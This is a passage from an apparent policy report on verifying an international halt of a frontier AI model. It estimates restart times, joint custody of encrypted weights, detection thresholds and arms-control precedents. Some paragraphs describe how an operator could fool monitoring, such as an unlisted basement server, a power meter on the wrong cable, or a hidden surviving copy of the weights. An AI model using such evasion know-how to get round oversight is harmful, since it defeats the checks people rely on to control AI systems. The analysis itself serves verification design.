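A single server can start quickly. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) puts the average time to return a failed GPU server to service at 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. A whole building takes longer to restart because cooling, networks and storage have to be working first.

The closest comparison to a planned halt comes from Cori, a 3.9-megawatt supercomputer in California. Its staff shut it down twice in October 2019 because the power company was cutting electricity to prevent wildfires. The trade magazine DCD reports that bringing everything back took six to eight hours each time after the power returned.

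Recovery from unplanned failures has taken longer. The network company Cloudflare lost all power at a data center in Oregon in November 2023 and needed about 72 hours to restart it. When the same site failed again in March 2024, the restart took about ten hours, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman in *Major data center power failure (again)*. The company had spent much of the time in between preparing for another failure, and an operator planning to break a halt could also rehearse a restart.

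The order in which systems restart also affects how long recovery takes. In March 2026, a Nebius cloud site took about nine and a half hours to recover from a series of power cuts. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* explains that some servers came back before the control software they depended on, so staff had to restart services by hand. Twelve days earlier, a brief power cut at another Nebius site affected customers for 22 hours, according to a similar post-mortem.

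South Korea's government had more trouble restarting after a fire in September 2025 damaged 96 of the 647 computer systems at a data center in Daejeon. Officials switched off the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. About 27 hours after cooling was restored, only 47 systems were running again, according to the same outlet's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*. M's sites should be easier to restart because they hold thousands of nearly identical servers and have no fire damage. Six hours to three days seems a reasonable range for restarting them.

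The grid could slow a restart. After the July 2024 fault in Virginia, about 1,260 megawatts of data centers stayed off the grid for hours, partly because some had to reconnect manually. *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, recommends agreeing with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. A halt agreement could set a similar limit. At five megawatts an hour, a 100-megawatt site would need 20 hours to return to full power. But an operator with its own generators could ignore the limit, and because one server needs only 16 kilowatts, some servers could be running long before the site reached full power.

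### Parts removed

If the chips have been taken out of the servers, people or robots have to put them back before the system can run again. There are no good measurements of how long this takes, but assembly times give a rough idea. StorageReview reports that a four-chip compute tray for NVIDIA's GB300 system takes about 100 minutes to assemble.

At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about 20,800 hours of work. If each site had 200 technicians on shift at all times, they would finish in a little over four days. NVIDIA's next design has no internal cables and cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18, which would reduce the four days to about six hours. Removing parts will therefore be a weaker safeguard on newer machines.

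The restart time also depends on where the removed parts are kept. If they are in a locked room down the hall, the four-day estimate applies. If they are in another country, the operator has to get them back or buy replacements. It can buy ordinary parts such as power cables in a shop, so the most useful parts to remove are the AI chips themselves.

Even replacing a whole cluster can be fast. NVIDIA says it and xAI built Colossus, which then had 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. An operator that still had its buildings, power and cooling might come close to the 19 days if it could get the chips.

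### Weights deleted

If no copy of M survives, the operator has to train it again. Scher and colleagues put the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose M took 100 times as much. A B300 can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and training might achieve a third of that. On all 150,000 chips, retraining M would take

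4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.8 million seconds, or about three weeks

Failures, further training and testing would add to this. But the operator would already have the data and the recipe, so it wouldn't need to repeat the months of earlier experiments. The time would also shrink as the operator got more chips. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then a year later the same run would take about five days.

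The table gives rough restart times for M, based on K3.1 Pro's size. The estimates for removed parts assume the operator has kept them on site.

| How the operator stopped M | One server | All three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Software off | About 5 minutes | About an hour |
| Power off | About 25 minutes | 6 hours to 3 days |
| Chips removed | About 4 hours | 5 to 7 days |
| Weights deleted, but a copy survives | Under half an hour | One to two hours |
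| Weights deleted everywhere | Over 1,000 years | At least three weeks |

Of these halts, only deleting the weights would prevent the operator from restarting M on a few hidden chips. It would also let the verifier use the published tests for hidden training, because the operator would need a huge training run to get M back. But the verifier can't tell which of the last two rows applies.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

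An operator can prove that it has wiped a particular disk by letting the verifier watch it fill the disk with random data or shred it. But proving that the model is gone would require doing the same for every device that might ever have held a copy, including backups, partners' machines and a portable drive in someone's desk.

Even an honest operator could fail to delete every copy of M. The three sites have 18,750 servers, and each might keep M on its own disk to speed up loading. If they all did, and staff had a one-in-10,000 chance of missing each copy, there would be an 85% chance that at least one survived. That copy would work as well as the original. Deleting an open model such as K3.1 Pro would be pointless because the operator could download it again.

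Developers also have reasons to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some users value particular models and researchers can still learn from old ones. A government could override such a promise, but a company that may have spent billions of dollars on a model and hopes to use it again would probably be reluctant to delete it.

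### Locking the weights away

Under joint custody, the operator would keep M but could not restart it alone. The two sides could encrypt the weights and split the key between them. In the simplest method, the operator's share is a random string of bits as long as the key. The verifier's share is the key with each bit flipped where the operator's string has a 1. Either share alone is useless, but combining them recovers the key.

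This has to happen on a machine that both sides trust, because an operator that made the key itself could keep a copy. The mutually verified data center that Harack and colleagues propose for checking confidential records might work. The verifier would also have to confirm that the file was M, perhaps by running it there and comparing its answers with earlier recordings. Otherwise the operator could lock up a worthless model and keep the real one.

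Under joint custody, a new government or a rogue general couldn't restart the locked copy without the other side's agreement. Thieves would get nothing from stealing the encrypted file. The operator would also be more willing to accept joint custody than deletion, since it could get M back when the agreement ended.

Splitting the key between the operator and the verifier would not prevent the operator from using a copy of the model it had made earlier. To rule that out, the model would have to be kept in secure hardware from training onward. Splitting the key also gives each side a permanent veto over restarting the model. If the verifier lost its share, or refused to return it after the agreement ended, the operator would permanently lose the model. Giving shares to several neutral countries, and requiring only some of them to restore the key, would reduce that risk.

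### Iran's year and M's hour

Nuclear negotiators have a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, the US government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The agreement aimed to lengthen it to at least a year, so that other countries would have time to react.

It did this by letting Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. Making enough material for a bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each centrifuge does about 0.9 a year, so 5,060 of them would need roughly 14 months. Starting with the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium would cut that to about a year.

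The one-year breakout time depended on Iran keeping to those limits. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran installed better centrifuges and stockpiled more highly enriched uranium. In July 2024 the US secretary of state said that Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks.

Training is the closest thing AI has to uranium enrichment, since it is slow and needs thousands of machines. An operator that halts M has already finished training it, so the operator resembles a state that has made its bomb material and put it in storage, except that M can be copied in minutes.

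A halt to developing new models is closer to the nuclear case. In an illustrative model by Gan, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a rival that had paused. Because the country's computing keeps growing, the time needed falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. If such a halt were broken, the other side would have months to react, rather than the hours or days it would have after a broken halt to using M.

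### How fast the alarm has to be

The verifier needs to detect a restart and respond before M has done serious harm:

detection time + response time < restart time + harmful running time

The last term is how long M would have to run before the other side could no longer catch up. It might be months if the operator wanted M for research, but only hours if it wanted M for a cyberattack.

Suppose the operator has cut the power, a restart takes ten hours, and M would be dangerous after two weeks of use. The verifier then has a little over 14 days to detect the restart and respond. Inspections every two months would be too infrequent. A power meter can raise an alarm within seconds, but governments may then take weeks to agree on what the alarm means before they respond. If M would be dangerous after an hour of use, the verifier would have 11 hours.

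The obvious response is for the rival to restart its own model. In that case

operator's head start = detection time + time to decide + rival's restart time − operator's restart time

If both sides have cut the power and need ten hours to restart, the restart times cancel out. If the rival takes an hour to detect the violation and three days to decide what to do, the operator would have M running for 73 hours before the rival's system was back. Slowing both restarts equally wouldn't shorten this lead, so it would help only if the rival used the extra time to stop the operator, for example by demanding an inspection. Removing the chips helps with this, because cameras and seals could reveal technicians putting them back days before M was running at scale.

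The second formula also gives a reason not to delete weights. If the rival had deleted its model while the operator kept M on a hidden drive, the rival would need at least three weeks to retrain, and the operator's head start would grow from three days to more than three weeks. Two sides that don't trust each other would be safer if both chose the same reversible kind of halt.

An agreement could also require advance notice of a restart. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months' notice of withdrawal. An operator that can restart M in an hour could ignore such a rule. If a neutral country held the chips and released them only after six months' notice, the operator would have to wait or find other chips.

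## How good must verification be before both sides will stop?

No verifier can be certain that a rival's model is off everywhere, but two rivals might still agree to stop. For that, the checks have to make cheating not worth the risk for the operator and leave the verifier confident enough to keep its own model off. Checks that achieve one of these may not achieve the other.

### When cheating is a bad bet

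Suppose that cheating on a halt would leave the operator better off by G than complying if nobody noticed, and worse off by L if the verifier caught it. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. The operator does better by complying when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, for example, a country gets 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody notices in time, and 1.0 if the other side finds out and restarts, in units chosen for illustration. G is therefore 0.7, L is 1.5, and the threshold is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. The table shows how the threshold rises with the payoff from secretly advancing.

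| Gain from cheating, compared with the loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| About half (Gan's example) | 32% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |

A government that expected M to give it a decisive lead over its rival would be near the bottom of the table. Few of the available checks can detect a small project reliably enough for that case. If a secret kept by 20 people has an 18% chance of leaking each year, the risk of a leak would deter the operator only if it stood to gain less than about a fifth of what it could lose.

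An agreement can work with weaker verification if it limits how much a side could gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification could make agreements more stable by making it harder for a cheater to build a large lead. A chip register that left room for only a few hidden copies of M would limit that lead even if inspectors never found the copies.

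The agreement could also raise L, for example with trade sanctions. In Gan's model, the only penalty is that the other side restarts, and that threat is not always credible. In one version, a renewed race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, so a leading country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join in. No amount of monitoring would then deter the rival. The threat may be more credible in a halt, because turning a finished model back on is a smaller step than resuming such a race.

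Detection also has to come in time. At the start of Gan's pause, 12 months are available. Monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to find a secret project is still enough to reach the 32% threshold, because some discoveries come much sooner. If the verifier had only two weeks to respond to a restart of M, the average would have to be about 37 days.

Researchers have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, when Cold War arms control prompted Dresher and Kuhn to develop "inspection games", according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). If inspectors always came, the operator would never cheat and the visits would be wasted, but if they never came, the operator would always cheat. In the usual solution, both sides act partly at random, so the operator sometimes cheats. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) explains that an inspector does better by committing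 to a plan in advance. A halt agreement should therefore state how often inspectors will come, but not when.

### When the verifier can afford to stop

At Gan's 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A verifier that isn't sure how its rival weighs the gains and losses of cheating will want a higher chance of catching it.

How good verification must be depends on how much a successful cheat would harm the verifier. Let A be how much better off the verifier is with a working agreement than with none, and F how much worse off it is if the rival fools it than if the agreement works. The verifier should stop if the chance that the rival is fooling it is below A ÷ F. In Gan's example, A is 1.5 and F is 1.9, so the verifier could accept a chance as high as 79%. The limit is this high because waiting while the rival advances is only slightly worse for the verifier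 than racing. If F were 20 times A, the limit would be 5%.

Now suppose the verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that the operator is still running M. It has a power meter, records from the chips and a monthly statement from an auditor. Each of these gives the all-clear for 95% of honest operators and 30% of cheats. If they fail independently, all three give the all-clear for 85.7% of honest operators (0.95³) but only 2.7% of cheats (0.3³). After three all-clears, the chance that the operator is cheating is

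0.2 × 0.027 ÷ (0.2 × 0.027 + 0.8 × 0.857) = 0.8%

This is well below the 5% limit. But one trick might fool all three. If M is on an unlisted server in a basement, the meter is on the wrong cable, the records come from the wrong chips and the auditor is looking at the wrong systems. Suppose that 30% of cheats use a trick like this and pass every check, while the rest fail every check. The chance is then

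0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.857) = 8%

The same three all-clears now leave the verifier with a suspicion of 7%, ten times as high as before, so it should not stop. One all-clear would have lowered its suspicion just as far, so the other two checks added nothing.

A fourth check that had the same error rates but wasn't affected by the basement trick would cut the 8% to 2.7%. Such a check is hard to find. A year of silence from 20 people who know about the server would cut the 8% only to about 7%.

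### How false alarms can end an honest agreement

Each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest operators. If both sides use all three every month and treat any alarm as a violation, two honest rivals have a 2% chance of keeping their agreement for a year. They could instead wait for two or three alarms in the same month.

| What counts as a violation | Cheats caught in a month if checks fail independently | Cheats caught in a month if one trick fools all three | Chance that an honest agreement lasts a year |
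|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 97% | 70% | 2% |
| At least two alarms | 78% | 70% | 84% |
| Three alarms | 34% | 70% | 99.7% |

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an operator that expects a false accusation has less to lose by cheating. If f is the chance that the verifier wrongly accuses an honest operator, and the accusation costs as much as a correct one, the threshold becomes

p > (G + f × L) ÷ (G + L)

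A 30% chance of a false accusation raises the threshold in Gan's example from 32% to 52%. Gan assumes that every finding is true, so the original model excludes false accusations.

An alarm doesn't have to end the agreement, though. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity and penalties that increase in steps, starting with measures such as extra inspections. The verifier could then use sensitive instruments to decide where to look, and restart its own model only if it finds stronger evidence.

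### What "effective" verification means

Arms-control negotiators also had to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told the US Senate that verification is effective if a country can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Under this standard, verification can be effective even if it misses violations too small to matter militarily.

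Governments disagree about how much verification is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley says neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

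Nobody has agreed on what would count as a significant violation for inference. One approach is to measure the total work M does, since a small deployment takes longer to do the same amount. The 157 servers that could support 1,000 researchers would do 4,710 server-days of work in a 30-day month, which would take one server almost 13 years. If the agreement was meant to stop M from speeding up research, that month's work might be a reasonable threshold, and one server would fall far below it. But total work is a poor measure of danger if M could plan a devastating cyberattack in an afternoon.

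Even the research project, which would use the equivalent of about 2,800 H100s, might escape outside detection. *How to Catch a GPU* claims that outsiders can detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000, but says this claim rests on a single analysis. Smaller facilities may also be detectable, but nobody has established the minimum size. The paper also leaves open how a state should respond to a violation, and verification can't meet Nitze's standard without a response.

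### Treaties with and without inspectors

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had some of the strictest inspections ever agreed. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States detected that Russia had tested a banned missile and accused it of a violation in 2014, but years of complaints failed to change Russia's behavior, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

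The Chemical Weapons Convention also has inspectors. In 2023 they confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 metric tons. But Syria used sarin in 2017, after joining the treaty and supposedly giving up its chemical weapons. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons program after signing. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

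States tend to accept inspectors where weapons are easy to recognize, so inspections alone may not explain the difference. Daley notes that a missile silo is large, fixed and hard to confuse with anything else, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley puts large AI clusters somewhere in between. Secret inference is closer to the fermenter, since a server running M looks just like one running a permitted model.

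### How soon could verification be good enough?

Researchers disagree about whether the main obstacle is technology or politics. In a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues concluded that serious effort could make data-center rules verifiable within a few years, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles. In a paper from the research organization RAND, Baker and colleagues also think verification is promising but list many research problems that would have to be solved first.

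*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems could be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. It suggests building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. But the paper is mainly about AI development that uses thousands of chips, so its argument doesn't cover a single hidden server.

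MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart designed their methods for a world in which the major powers want to cooperate on AI as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the September 11 attacks. They think verification would still be necessary then, because a country could break its promises. It is unclear whether governments would ever become that alarmed without a disaster.

According to AI Frontiers, the whole-lab inspections it proposes could begin as soon as governments had the political will. If either country refused to let inspectors in, the other could still slow its progress with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks. Those measures would make cheating less attractive, but they could also start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

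Daley argues that better technology or more access may not be enough to satisfy both sides. Inspectors who can see enough to verify an agreement can also learn military and commercial secrets, so states restrict what they see. These restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand even more access. Better data analysis can make this worse because it also reveals more secrets. Daley recommends systems that let the inspected side check exactly what information the verifier has received.

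Other skeptics point to distrust and competition. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) call the science of verification "nascent" and warn that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to slow down. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, because China might not. Some skeptics doubt the leaders themselves, as in the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), though its full headline adds "Don't count them out either."

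These positions are partly compatible, because the optimists are mostly considering large projects in data centers, while the skeptics mostly doubt that governments will agree to anything. Neither group has shown that a verifier could find one hidden copy of a finished model.

### Where governments stood in early December 2026

None of the understandings that the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 required either country to halt a deployed AI system. The American order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June was one government's decision about a company in its own country.

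After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they set up the dialogue, planned its next exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. During a halt, such a channel could let an operator explain a suspicious reading before the rival restarted its own systems.

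Neither government had accepted a slowdown. Leicht and Singer report that in September China dismissed American companies' calls for one as "fearmongering", although they think China's position could change. At a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global AI rules while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

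The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. An army could run M all day under such a rule, as long as a person made the final decision.

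The same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad. That could make it harder for a Chinese operator to rent machines for a hidden copy of M, but it also shows how little the two governments trust each other. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments, though without committing them to anything. On November 24, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European authors, published a paper on how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each side could check. They discuss three approaches, based on human oversight, technical proof and the infrastructure that AI runs on.

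Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents.
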